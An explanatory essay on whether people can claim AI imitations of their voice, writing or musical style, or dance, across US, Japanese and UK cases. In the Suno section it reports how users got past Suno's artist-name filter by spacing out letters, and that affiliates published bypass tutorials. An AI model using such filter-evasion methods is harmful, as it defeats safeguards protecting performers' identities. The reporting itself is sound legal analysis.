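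The request, the refusal and the similar voice are much like the facts of *Midler*. But OpenAI said that Sky was the natural voice of another actress. The Washington Post then reported that the company had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson, and that the actress's agent said nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film. If that is right, the refusal is weak evidence of how OpenAI chose the voice. Altman's post is better evidence that the company was happy to benefit from the resemblance once it existed. No court ruled on the dispute, so it is still unclear whether benefiting in that way would have been enough to make OpenAI liable.

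Greene's evidence is mostly the resemblance between the voices. His *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) alleges that NotebookLM's default male host has his "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms". The *Complaint* does not expressly claim the host's filler words as his, though he has claimed them in an interview. He also cites an unnamed forensic company, which used four voice-recognition models to compare recordings of him with the host. The scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. The company regards anything above 0.5 as relatively strong evidence of a single speaker, and concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene.

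The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they might seem, because a well-cast actor could score as high as a clone. Some press reports described the result as 53% to 60% confidence that Google used Greene's voice, which makes a similarity score sound like a probability. As a check, the company also compared the host with a few other NPR presenters and found much less similarity, although one recording reached 0.35. This suggests that the host doesn't just have a generic NPR voice, but it doesn't show where the voice came from.

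No court has yet tested Google's account of the hired actor. Coats reports that an October 2026 ruling let the suit go forward by rejecting Google's demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. Greene can now try to find out who the actor was, what Google asked for at the audition and which recordings it used for training.

The answers could affect which of his claims survives. One relies on section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which covers the use of a person's voice. The Ninth Circuit held that this section did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. If Google did use an actor, Greene may have to rely on the common-law claim that Midler won, which would require him to show that Google imitated him on purpose.

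A Tokyo court has come closest to a general rule about AI voices. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime voice actor known for his baritone, sued TikTok over an anonymous account that used a voice like his to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The defence was that the voice was not Tsuda's but a similar one generated by AI. KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* quotes the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, as saying that a voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". She said that using a voice without permission, with the obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal, infringes publicity rights. No Japanese court had recognised such a right in a voice before.

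But the Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's demand that TikTok delete the videos, because the account had already closed. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), the court did not decide whether the account had infringed Tsuda's own rights. The ruling is therefore only a trial court's statement of principle. Before the ruling, Japanese publicity rights had rested on a 2012 Supreme Court decision about names and portraits, and on non-binding government guidance on voices.

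Takahashi's emphasis on intention suits the facts, because the account's operator would have found it hard to claim that the resemblance was accidental. The account was called "Nanami", and one of Tsuda's best-known characters is Kento Nanami, from the series *Jujutsu Kaisen*.

### Resemblance by chance

Coincidence is a more plausible defence for a company that never mentions the person. Suppose that one voice in 1,000 is close enough to a particular synthetic voice to fool the speaker's friends (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one). Among 10,000 professional broadcasters, about ten would sound like it, and the chance that none would is less than one in 20,000. All ten might sincerely believe that the company had copied them, and their friends and colleagues would agree.

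Even proof that the company had copied somebody would not help any of the ten much. If it had cloned one of the 10,000 broadcasters, about eleven would sound like the result (the person it cloned and ten others who matched by chance). A broadcaster who knew only that he sounded like the voice would have about one chance in eleven of being the source.

The same arithmetic weakens the forensic company's check on other NPR presenters. If one voice in 1,000 matches, then almost certainly none of a handful of presenters will match, whether or not Google copied Greene. A more useful check would compare Google's AI voice with the voices of thousands of broadcasters and report how many scored as high as Greene.

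NPR commissioned a laboratory at Arizona State University to compare the Sky voice with those of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others, but that still leaves about twelve actresses whose voices were at least as similar. Some of the laboratory's models rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as closer than hers.

Coincidence is less likely if a synthetic voice shares someone's pacing and verbal habits as well as their timbre, because fewer people will match it on every count. If only one in ten of the matching broadcasters also shared those habits, one of the original ten would remain. This is why it helps Greene to plead cadence and mannerisms. But public-radio presenters tend to share a manner of speaking, and Greene himself learned at NPR to imagine that he was addressing a friend in the room. For presenters like him,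 the true rate of chance matches could be much higher than one in 1,000.

Fame also helps rule out coincidence. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 broadcasters are household names. The synthetic voice is almost certain to resemble some broadcaster by accident, but the chance that it resembles at least one of those 50 is only about 5%. So a match with a famous voice deserves more suspicion than a match with an obscure one, unless the famous person was simply the first comparison that came to listeners' minds.

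### What intent and recordings add

When Oetken rejected the trademark claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, he considered a new voice actor who happens to sound like Lehrman or Sage. Federal trademark law does not require intent, so if it protected a working actor's voice as such, the established actor could sue the newcomer over a coincidental resemblance. Oetken was unwilling to let performers "sue their doppelgangers".

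He resolved this by distinguishing a voice that works as a brand from one that is the product being sold. He compared the actors' voices to a calendar's photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth's daughters had failed to block the calendar with trademark law because the pictures showed what was in it, not who had made it. Likewise, Lehrman's clients buy narration, and listeners don't usually take his voice as a sign of which company produced the narration.

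*Midler* treats the newcomer differently because it requires deliberate imitation. Hedwig was free to sing in her own voice for any advertiser. The agency went wrong when it told her to sound like Midler, who had refused. Two commercials that sound identical can therefore be treated differently depending on intent. The requirement also protects people who naturally sound like someone famous, who are often left out of talk about stolen voices. If Google's account is true, NotebookLM uses an actor's natural voice, and he would lose work if Google were ordered to remove it because he sounds like someone better known.

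Companies rarely write down an intention to copy someone, so courts have to infer it. An approach to the original performer is good evidence, especially if the company made it before casting the replacement. Instructions to the replacement are better evidence. Marketing that alludes to the original, or a name like "Nanami", shows at least that the seller hoped listeners would make the connection.

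The case is harder when a company copies nobody but learns from the public that its voice sounds like a particular person, and keeps using it. Google has known of Greene's complaint since at least January 2026. Continuing to use the voice after that is arguably a choice to profit from the resemblance. But if companies had to withdraw such voices, anyone who sounded enough like one could veto it, including any of the ten broadcasters in the example, and the hired actor would have no say. A more defensible rule might require the company to avoid encouraging the confusion and to say plainly that the voice is not that person's. None of the rulings described here requires even that.

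If a voice was made from someone's recordings, the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. If Lovo made "Kyle Snow" from Lehrman's files, it doesn't matter how many other men sound like Lehrman, because the company took its material from him. Using recordings can also give rise to claims that don't depend on whether listeners recognise the voice. Sage can sue over the use of her own recording in a sales pitch even if nobody recognised her, and a buyer can breach a contract limiting how the recordings may be used even if nobody else hears the result.

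Yet a person can have a claim about their voice even if none of their recordings were used, as Midler did when Hedwig imitated her. Nor does using someone's recordings automatically give them such a claim. A developer might train a model on thousands of broadcasters, Greene among them, and produce a host who sounds like none of them. Greene would then have little basis for saying that the host uses his identity. Any complaint would be about copying his programmes, and a broadcaster may own the copyright in those. Oetken left open whether training is fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying.

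### Voices that few people know

Lehrman and Sage worked regularly, but most of the public would not know their names. That would probably defeat a claim under *Midler*, which requires a widely known voice. Even Greene might have some difficulty, because people can know a voice from the radio without being able to say whose it is. Will Oremus reports in *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it* that *Morning Edition* had about 13 million listeners when Greene co-hosted it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Oremus that the courts will have to decide whether ordinary people would recognise Greene's voice in NotebookLM.

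One argument for requiring fame is that an advertiser who imitates Midler benefits from the affection people already have for her, which imitating a stranger would not provide. The requirement also screens out many of the coincidences described above.

However, it fits badly with how voice actors make a living. Clients hire Lehrman for his tone and delivery, so a clone with both can replace him even if no listener has heard of him. The clone could hurt him more than an imitation hurts a star, because a star can still get work because of their fame.

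New York's Civil Rights Law suits people like him better, since it protects "any living person" and requires only that the voice be recognisable. Oetken accepted statements from people in the industry that they recognised the clones, so the general public need not recognise the voice. But a claim expires one year after first publication, which disadvantages people who are slow to discover a clone. Lovo had been publicising the voices for longer than that, but Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new speech, which might count as fresh publication each time. That reasoning might not help an actor whose cloned voice appeared in a single advertisement.

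Most unknown performers will depend on their contracts, and Oremus notes that many of these license a voice for a wide range of uses. Lehrman and Sage were unusual because they asked their buyers in writing what they intended to do and kept the answers. Even a careful contract doesn't help against a company that uses recordings it finds online and never deals with the performer. Book narrators are now testing what other claims they have. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in August Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss cases brought by narrators and others who say their voices were used to develop AI systems.

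## Does anyone have a claim to a writing, musical or visual style?

Tom Waits won his case over the Doritos jingle because the singer copied his voice. Frito-Lay wanted the jury to be told that anyone may sing in his style, but the Ninth Circuit thought the instructions about his voice were clear enough without that. The difference between voice and style matters to Waits again. In 2026 lawyers typed his name, with a space between the letters, into Suno, a service that generates songs from written requests. It produced a blues-rock track called "Tin Cup Psalm", which they say evokes his half-growled singing. If the track imitates only his songwriting and arrangements, *Waits v. Frito-Lay* gives him little help.

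### Borrowing an author's manner or her material

Suppose a living crime novelist writes in short, verbless sentences, sets her books in rainy harbour towns and ends each chapter on a line of dialogue. Her detective, Ines Vale, is a deaf former customs officer who lip-reads suspects from her van and feeds a one-legged gull. A fan asks a chatbot for two stories. The first has the same kind of sentences, setting and dialogue endings, but its detective is a retired schoolteacher investigating a poisoning at a swimming club. The second includes Vale, her van and the gull, and reuses two paragraphs from the novelist's third novel with a few words changed.

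A US court would set aside the unprotected elements, then compare each story with the novels. Copyright doesn't protect sentence length, wet weather or a habit of ending on dialogue, so the novelist would have almost no claim over the first story. The two paragraphs in the second story are her expression, even with a few words changed. She could probably also claim the character of Vale, because US courts protect characters who are distinctive and consistently drawn. The Ninth Circuit has protected the Batmobile on this basis. A detective who was merely tired and divorced would be too ordinary to qualify.

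Style can still count as evidence of infringement when someone has also copied specific details. In 1987 a federal judge in New York ruled that Columbia Pictures' poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which shows Manhattan large and the rest of the world small. The studio was free to use the idea of a map of the world as a self-centred New Yorker sees it, but its poster also copied particular buildings. The judge counted the similar drawing style against the studio too, calling style "one ingredient of 'expression'".

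Courts have come closer to protecting a style in music. In 2015 a jury found that "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one in 2018. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, dissenting, wrote that her colleagues had let Gaye's family "accomplish what no one has before: copyright a musical style". The majority denied this and said its decision rested largely on the limits of what an appeal court may review.

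If the law recognised a right in style, the artist might not end up owning it. Fantasy Records, John Fogerty's former label, owned the copyright in songs he had written for Creedence Clearwater Revival. It sued him, claiming that a later song of his copied one of them, and a jury cleared him in 1988. If copyright covered style as well as songs, Fogerty might have needed Fantasy's permission to keep writing in his own style.

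### Typing a musician's name into Suno

Jason Isbell, an Americana singer-songwriter, has sued over AI imitation without claiming to own a style. He filed a proposed class action against Suno in Boston on 31 August 2026 with David Lowery of the band Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. Music Business Worldwide noted that the 84-page complaint contains no copyright claim. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the four disclaim ownership of "any genre, style, or musical idea" and say they don't want to stop people or machines from making the blues. They object to the commercial use of their names and identities.

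They allege that Suno collected recordings from across the internet and paired them with the performers' names during training. Each name became what they call a "retrieval key", which a user can type to receive a song, a description and a cover picture that suggest the named person. They accept that a streaming service may list musicians by name, because the name leads listeners to the musician's own records, but they argue that on Suno it leads to a substitute.

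The lawyers entered only a name. This removes the worry about coincidence that arises in David Greene's case against Google, because any trace of the musician in the song must have come from the name. It doesn't show that a listener would recognise the musician, and some examples are much stronger than others.

| What the lawyers typed | What Suno returned | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Forsyth | A blues-rock song called "Guy Forsyth" | Suno might name a song after any stranger, but the blues probably came from what it had learned about him |
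| Carly Simon | A song described as "1970s soft rock singer-songwriter" | Suno linked her to a decade and genre that she shares with many others |
| The Chicks | "Feather Count", country-pop with fiddle and female harmonies, and a chorus beginning "Chicks, chicks" | The music suits the band, but the title and chorus seem to take its name as an ordinary word |
| m i c h a e l j a c k s o n | Two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a white glove in the picture and the dance in the lyrics | Suno used facts about one man |

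The Michael Jackson songs are the hardest to explain as imitations of a genre alone. For most of the others, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the person and how much from the genre. For Isbell himself, Suno v5 produced a song with the description "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar". The complaint says that the song imitates his clear vocals and country twang, but many male singers in Nashville share those traits. A better test would be to generate some songs from "Jason Isbell" and others from "contemporary Americana", then ask his fans to sort them.

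Courts have not settled how much resemblance the law requires. Isbell and the others rely on *White v. Samsung* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit let Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sue over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a similar game board. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. Judge Alex Kozinski later objected that the court had made it unlawful for advertisers to remind people of a celebrity. Yet in *Waits*, which the same court decided that year, the jury had been told that reminding listeners of the singer was not enough. The musicians rely heavily on the word "evoke", so they need the reasoning in *White*.

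They also want to drop the fame requirement that limits claims under *Midler*. They argue that if typing a session player's name into Suno produces playing like his, Suno has itself shown that his identity is valuable enough to use. Dropping the requirement would help people like Calle, who has played on more than 1,700 albums, most of them under other people's names.

#### Suno's defences

Suno asked the court to dismiss the case in early November. Its lawyers compared a prompt to a producer in a studio asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", according to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. On this view, a musician's name is shorthand for a sound, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers its use. Musicians do use names this way. Guitarists learn "Travis picking", named after Merle Travis, and drummers know the "Bo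 Diddley beat". It would be strange if either man's heirs could charge people for using the phrase.

Suno also says that it converts names into genre terms before they reach its model, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians reply that users can easily get round this. They say that putting spaces between the letters worked for Taylor Swift and Bad Bunny, and that people who earn commission from Suno have published tutorials on avoiding the conversion. They also say that when Suno rejected the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe, it still produced a salsa song that imitated his slightly nasal voice.

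They also say that the pop-up offering "similar styles" in place of a name proves that Suno knows who the musician is. This argument is weaker, since any filter has to recognise a name to block it. A list matching names to genres could produce the same suggestions without containing anything about how the musician sings.

Suno also argues that the user, not Suno, types the name. The musicians answer that their complaint is about what Suno did earlier, when it built a product that responds to names. That answer makes it harder for them to rebut Suno's argument that federal copyright law displaces their state claims, because Congress chose to leave style unprotected and states may not create "a shadow state law IP regime". The more the musicians stress what happened before anyone typed a prompt, the more their case resembles a complaint about copying recordings to train a model, which copyright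 law governs. If they stress the songs instead, Suno can point to the users who asked for them. They can answer both defences by arguing that Suno took the link between a name and a person's way of performing, a link that no recording's owner could have licensed.

They also allege that Suno broke an Illinois law on biometric data by measuring singers' pitch, resonance and breathing and storing the results as "voiceprints" without the written consent the law requires. If that is right, Suno could be liable even if nobody recognised a musician in its songs.

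The most worrying demonstration in the complaint concerns advertising. A paying Suno user can save a voice from one song and use it in another. The lawyers saved the voice from "Feather Count" and used it to sing "Have you driven a Ford lately". Forty years earlier, Young & Rubicam hired Ula Hedwig to sound like Bette Midler for Ford. A Suno customer could now make a similar advertisement without hiring a singer. The advertiser would face a claim much like Midler's if listeners recognised The Chicks. Klein notes that Suno itself has already withdrawn an advertisement involving Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it.

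#### The amended complaint and the Presley suit

No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint that brought the number of named plaintiffs to 20, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. The Tokyo Ticker explains that she did so because the new complaint had replaced the one Suno was attacking, and that Suno can make the same arguments again. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) is less careful and presents the denial as a judge keeping the case alive.

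The new version also challenges Suno's v6 model, released in September 2026, which the company says it built from scratch using only licensed music. The musicians say that v6 still accepts their names, producing accordion-led folk-punk for "Franz Nicolay" and trombone salsa for "Willie Colón". If so, the case would separate permission to train on recordings from permission to use a performer's identity, which a record label may have no right to license. Suno's agreement with Warner Music lets artists choose whether to allow the use of their names and voices.

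Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that Elvis Presley's rights holders also sued Suno in a California federal court in November 2026, and that the owners of rights in Eminem's music sued it in a separate case. The Presley claimants combine claims that Isbell keeps separate. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis produced with ChatGPT, lists claims for copying compositions and claims under Tennessee law for simulating Presley's voice. One Tennessee provision covers technology whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness. Suno will presumably say that its purpose is to make new songs, and that Presley is one of millions of musicians it learned from.

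Presley's case supports a voice claim better than Isbell's supports an identity claim, since most listeners would recognise Presley unaided. But it is a poor test of whether anybody owns a style, because a court could find for his estate on the ground that a track sounds like Presley singing, without ruling on songs that only sound like music from 1956.

### Artists' names and the look of their work

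Illustrators faced the same question about names before musicians did. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that one website's collection of requests to the image generator Stable Diffusion included about 93,000 that named Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes. Rutkowski worried that people searching for his paintings would find only imitations. That harms his name as much as his style, because the imitations would be harder to confuse with his work if nobody had labelled them with his name.

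Rutkowski later joined *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit that the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists filed in California in January 2023 against the makers of image generators. The artists first argued that offering pictures "in the style of" a named artist violated the right of publicity. Judge William Orrick dismissed that claim in October 2023 because they had not shown that the companies used these particular artists' names to sell anything. He also dismissed most of the other claims, but kept one over the copying of Andersen's images for training. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Generative AI Journey Continues* explains, he let the artists try again.

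The artists came back with two claims under federal trademark law against Midjourney, one of the image companies. The first was false endorsement. Midjourney's chief executive had shared a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles its software could produce, and the artists said customers would take the names as a sign of approval. The second concerned trade dress, the overall look of a product when buyers treat it as a sign of who made it, like the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. Each artist described a set of recurring subjects, colours and techniques as their trade dress.

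In August 2024 Orrick let both claims go forward, along with the main copyright claims. Manatt's *Artists’ Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles* reports that Orrick also excused the artists from listing every work they said Midjourney had used, partly because the training collection was so large. He decided only that the claims were plausible enough to investigate, not that any of the artists has a protectable trade dress. He scheduled the trial for 2027.

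Trade dress is the nearest thing US law offers to ownership of a visual style. In 1992 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the sale of pictures that resembled Itzchak Tarkay's paintings of women in cafés, although they copied no single painting. Critics objected that the ruling gave Tarkay protection under trademark law that copyright law had refused him. The Supreme Court has since made such claims harder to win by requiring proof that buyers connect a product's design with one source. An illustrator with a devoted following might be able to prove that, but most commissioned illustrators would struggle, because the reader of a novel seldom knows who drew the cover.

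In July 2026 a court dismissed an illustrator's claims over AI-made covers for books published by Hachette. Such covers test whether style itself has any protection, because a publisher that wants a familiar look no longer has to hire the person known for it. An illustrator who loses a commission this way is harmed, but to claim copyright infringement they would have to point to a picture whose details reappear on the cover, as Steinberg did with his buildings.

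### Putting the wrong name on the work

Courts are much more willing to act against an imitation when it names the imitated person as its author. Alan Clark was a British Conservative politician whose published diaries were famous for their indiscretion about his colleagues and his love affairs. In 1997 London's *Evening Standard* began a column of spoof entries, with his photograph and headings such as "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". A short introduction explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining what Clark might write.

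Clark sued the paper's owner for passing off and false attribution, and won on both in *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998). Passing off is an English claim for misleading customers in a way that trades on someone's reputation. False attribution is presenting a work as someone's when they did not write it. Mr Justice Lightman found that a substantial number of readers would take the column for Clark's own work, because the heading and photograph were prominent, the introduction was not, and people skim newspapers.

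False attribution is an unusually good fit for AI imitation. Section 84 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the right to any person, whether or not they have ever published anything, and they need not prove a financial loss. It lasts for twenty years after death. It also leaves style alone. Lightman did not forbid the *Standard* from parodying Clark's manner, and the paper could have gone on if it had made Bradshaw's authorship plain enough. (Exceptions for parody and pastiche are a different matter, since they excuse the use of copyright material.)

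The rule would apply to someone who used a chatbot to generate a diary in a politician's style and posted it under the politician's name, but not to someone who posted the same text under the heading "written by AI in the style of" that politician. Cases in between would depend, as Clark's did, on what readers notice. In 2023 Jane Friedman, an American writer on publishing, found books for sale on Amazon under her name that she had not written and believed were AI-generated. Those books could damage her even if they imitated her prose badly, because they carried her name.

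US law has no general equivalent for writers. A 1990 federal statute lets artists object to the use of their names on works they did not make, but it covers only paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and certain photographs. An American author would have to use trademark law or the right of publicity, and buyers may have claims of their own. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* describes a fan's lawsuit against Sony over songs on a posthumous Michael Jackson album, which she alleged an impersonator had sung. The California Supreme Court held that Sony's marketing statements about authenticity could violate consumer protection law. Sony and Jackson's estate later settled and took the songs off streaming services. The fan's claim was that she had bought something under a false description, so it did not depend on whether anyone had wronged Jackson.

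A disclaimer doesn't remove every objection to using a name. BusinessGhana's *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool* reports that Grammarly withdrew a tool that gave writing advice "inspired by" named experts after those experts protested. They had reason to object even if no reader thought they were giving the advice themselves, because the company was using their reputations to sell its product.

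### ChatGPT and the "exact style" of Stephen King

In July 2026 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles requests to write like a famous author. When a user asks for a scene in Stephen King's style, ChatGPT now replies that it can't write in his "exact style or closely imitate his distinctive voice" and offers something original with "small-town dread" instead. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, tested the change by asking for the opening of the *Odyssey* as King might tell it. ChatGPT declined to mimic him, then wrote a version with conversational narration, creeping dread and vivid small details, which it described as "the hallmarks of his style".

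It is less clear which authors the change covers. An audit published that month found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living writers such as Amy Tan but still imitated Dickens and Hemingway. By 28 July it had begun to refuse for dead authors too, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), and Hajdari (2026) lists Agatha Christie and Hemingway among those it refused to imitate. Yet Keverenge got it to imitate Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe without difficulty. The later results would all fit a rule against imitating authors who still have books in copyright, as Christie and Hemingway do. OpenAI has not explained the change and, according to Slashdot, did not answer a request for comment.

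Copyright is an odd basis for the rule, because it doesn't protect King's style either. The first of the two crime stories above would be lawful whether its author was alive or dead. But a company in OpenAI's position has a practical reason to refuse. Authors are suing OpenAI for training on their books, and one complaint cites ChatGPT's "uncanny ability" to produce similar text. Any good imitation of King could become evidence in such a case. Refusing to write imitations limits that evidence, though it doesn't remove any book from the model.

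The rule protects authors imperfectly because it is easy to get around. King's hallmarks are most of what a casual reader would recognise as King, so a user who accepts the offer of "broad qualities" may get much of what they were refused. A user can also ask for those qualities without naming him. There is no obvious dividing line between close imitation and broad resemblance, much as listeners found no point at which a blend of two cloned voices stopped being one person's.

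Suno's genre terms are much broader. "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock" describes hundreds of bands, while conversational narration and creeping dread in a small town come close to describing one novelist. A company could apply Suno's policy to books by replacing "Stephen King" with "horror, contemporary, American". That would be more consistent, because it would remove everything particular to him. But it would also make the chatbot much less useful to a student who wants to understand how King builds suspense, which the student has every right to study.

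Some names are hard to filter because the adjectives made from them have become ordinary words. "Kafkaesque" and "Lovecraftian" are in dictionaries. A filter that blocked them would block ordinary English, but one that allowed them would give Kafka less protection than a novelist whose name hasn't become a common adjective.

The most defensible line would depend on whether readers attribute the output to a particular writer. Suppose a company showed people a passage of ChatGPT's horror writing and asked who wrote it. If they answered "Stephen King" far more often than they did for horror stories by other writers, the passage would be too close. This test would catch an imitation of King even if the request described him without naming him, and it would allow a generic story even if the request named him. But the result would also depend on the writer's fame. Readers can't identify a poet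 they have never heard of, so a model could copy her style exactly and still pass. The test would also count against newcomers in a small genre, whose work may remind readers of its best-known writer even if they haven't copied that writer.

Companies are unlikely to convene readers for each request, so filters will probably keep using names, which are easy to check. Such filters stop the weakest kind of imitation, but the imitations that trained readers favoured in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues came from fine-tuning. Anyone with an author's e-books and their own model can still fine-tune it, regardless of what ChatGPT refuses to do.

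## Can dance, gesture and mannerism belong to a person?

US copyright would protect the crime novelist's detective and paragraphs, but not her habit of writing short sentences. Similarly, it can protect a choreographer's dance, but not the individual steps or the way a particular dancer moves. Someone who objects that a company has copied how she moves has to rely on identity law, and courts have accepted only a handful of such claims.

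### What a choreographer can own

Under the US copyright law of 1909, choreographers could register a dance only as a drama, which shut out dances without a story or emotion. Hanya Holm became the first to register a dance in 1952, when she submitted her choreography for the Broadway musical *Kiss Me, Kate* in a notation that records movement as abstract symbols, according to the Library of Congress' *Find Dance in Copyright* (2022). Congress gave choreography a category of its own in the Copyright Act of 1976.

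The US Copyright Act doesn't define choreography. The Copyright Office defines it as a related series of dance movements and patterns organised into "a coherent whole", and the Ninth Circuit adopted that definition in *Kyle Hanagami v. Epic Games, Inc* (2023). Copyright also requires the choreographer to have fixed the dance in some lasting form, such as video, notation or photographs, so a solo improvised at a wedding has no copyright if nobody records it.

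| Movement | Will the Office register it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ballet or modern dance, on video or in notation | Yes | It is an original arrangement of movements into a whole |
| The basic waltz step, the grapevine, second position in ballet | No | Choreographers need single steps as writers need words |
| A footballer's touchdown dance | No | A few simple movements are too little, even if they are distinctive |
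| Folk and line dances | No | They are social dances |
| Aerobics routines and yoga positions | No | The movements serve a practical purpose |
| A basketball player's unique slam dunk | No | It is an athletic activity |

Copyright excludes exercise because of the idea-expression distinction. The Copyright Office's manual, quoted by Alison Hall on the Library's copyright blog, rules out sequences that "purportedly improve one's health or physical or mental condition". The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Bikram's Yoga College of India v. Evolation Yoga* (2015). Bikram Choudhury had arranged 26 yoga poses and two breathing exercises into a fixed sequence, and his college sued a rival studio that taught it. The judges held that the sequence was a system for improving health, which copyright never protects, even if it might loosely count as a dance. Choudhury could hold copyright in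 his book about the sequence, but other people could still do the poses in that order.

A copy of a dance can infringe copyright even if nobody could learn the dance from it. The estate of the choreographer George Balanchine sued the publisher Macmillan over a book of photographs of his *Nutcracker*. The trial judge sided with Macmillan because no company could restage the ballet from still pictures. In *Horgan v. Macmillan* (1986), the federal appeals court in New York reversed, ruling that photographs can infringe the copyright in a dance. On that reasoning, a few seconds of generated video might infringe too.

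Alfonso Ribeiro, who played Carlton Banks in the sitcom *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, had more trouble protecting the dance that made his character famous. He sued Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, and another games company, Take-Two Interactive, for selling it as an "emote", a short animation that players buy for their characters to perform. The Copyright Office refused to register the dance in early 2019. Its letter, quoted in Techdirt's *One Of The People Suing Fortnite Over 'Stolen' Dance Steps* (2019), describes three steps, the last of them a hand descending from above the head with fluttering fingers. Ribeiro dropped both suits that March, days after the Supreme Court ruled in another case that copyright owners can't sue until the Office has acted on their application.

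The Office conceded that a simple routine may contain "more than a trivial amount of original authorship" but called this "irrelevant". The personality Ribeiro brought to the routine is much of the reason people remember it, but Inside Edition's *Alfonso Ribeiro Told He Can't Copyright the 'Carlton' Dance* adds that this made no difference either.

### Two seconds of a five-minute dance

The choreographer Kyle Hanagami got further against Epic. In 2017 he posted a five-minute dance to Charlie Puth's song "How Long", and he later registered the dance. In 2020 Epic began selling an emote called "It's Complicated" for about five dollars. Hanagami alleged that Epic had copied four of the emote's sixteen counts, about two seconds of movement, from the part of his dance set to the chorus.

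The trial judge dismissed the case. He broke the dance into poses, which nobody can own, and considered the two-second routine too short to protect. That left only the whole five-minute dance to compare with the emote, and they looked very different.

The Ninth Circuit revived Hanagami's copyright claim in November 2023. The judges wrote that reducing a dance to poses was like reducing music to notes. Choreographers also choose timing, transitions, pauses, energy and the use of space, and copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of these elements even though it protects none of them alone. Hanagami had alleged that the footwork, the movement of the arms, hands and head, and the tempo all matched, which was enough at that stage for the claim to proceed.

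The judges also rejected the argument that the four counts were too short. Their court had previously held that seven notes of a song's chorus could be enough for infringement, and Hanagami said the four counts were the most recognisable part of his dance. It also did not matter whether the Office would have registered those counts alone, because they were part of a longer dance that it had registered. Ribeiro, by contrast, could not rely on a longer work of his own.

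The court left open how close a copy must be. If a choreographer has a wide range of creative choices, a copy infringes when it is "substantially similar". If the range is narrow, as with a painting of a red ball on a blank canvas, the copy must be "virtually identical". Under the stricter standard, a games company could probably avoid liability by changing a few arm movements. Hanagami and Epic resolved their case in February 2024, before a court had settled which standard applied (Bloomberg Law, *Epic Games Resolves Choreographer Suit Over Fortnite Dance Move*, 2024).

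A dance by Kelley Heyer raised a harder question about what counts as choreography. In 2024 she invented a TikTok dance to the chorus of Charli XCX's song "Apple", and it spread quickly. Epic licensed it for *Fortnite* that December, Tubefilter reports. The gaming platform Roblox released its own version while still discussing a licence with her, and she sued, alleging that Roblox had made $123,000 from it. Roblox replied that she had already agreed to a price by email and had never registered the dance. (The price was $9,000 according to BBC's *Creator of Charli XCX Apple dance settles Roblox lawsuit*, and $7,500 according to Mondaq's *roblox spills the tea on the apple dance lawsuit*.)

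They settled in September 2025, so no court decided whether the dance was choreography. Heyer would have faced the awkward argument that a TikTok dance succeeds when millions of untrained people can do it, and the easier it is, the more it resembles the social dances that copyright excludes.

### The dance and the dancer

Suppose Hanagami teaches his routine to two dancers. One snaps into each position, while the other arrives a fraction late and lets her arms trail behind her. Both are performing his work. If a third dancer uses the trailing arms in her own routine, she has copied the second dancer's manner, but nobody has a copyright claim against her.

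Trailing arms can still be part of a copyrighted dance. If Hanagami had told every dancer to trail her arms at that moment and filmed the result, he could count the delay among his choices of timing and energy. But copyright protects a movement only as part of a particular composition, so it doesn't cover a habit that a dancer carries from one dance to the next.

Software can copy a dance or a dancer's manner. To copy a dance, a program marks the position of the dancer's joints in each frame of a video, then moves an animated figure through the same positions. To copy a manner, a developer can train a model on many recordings of one dancer until it produces steps she never performed, in the way she would probably have performed them. Copying the dance could infringe the choreographer's copyright. The dancer would have no copyright claim over the new steps, and any claim over the training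 footage would usually belong to whoever filmed it.

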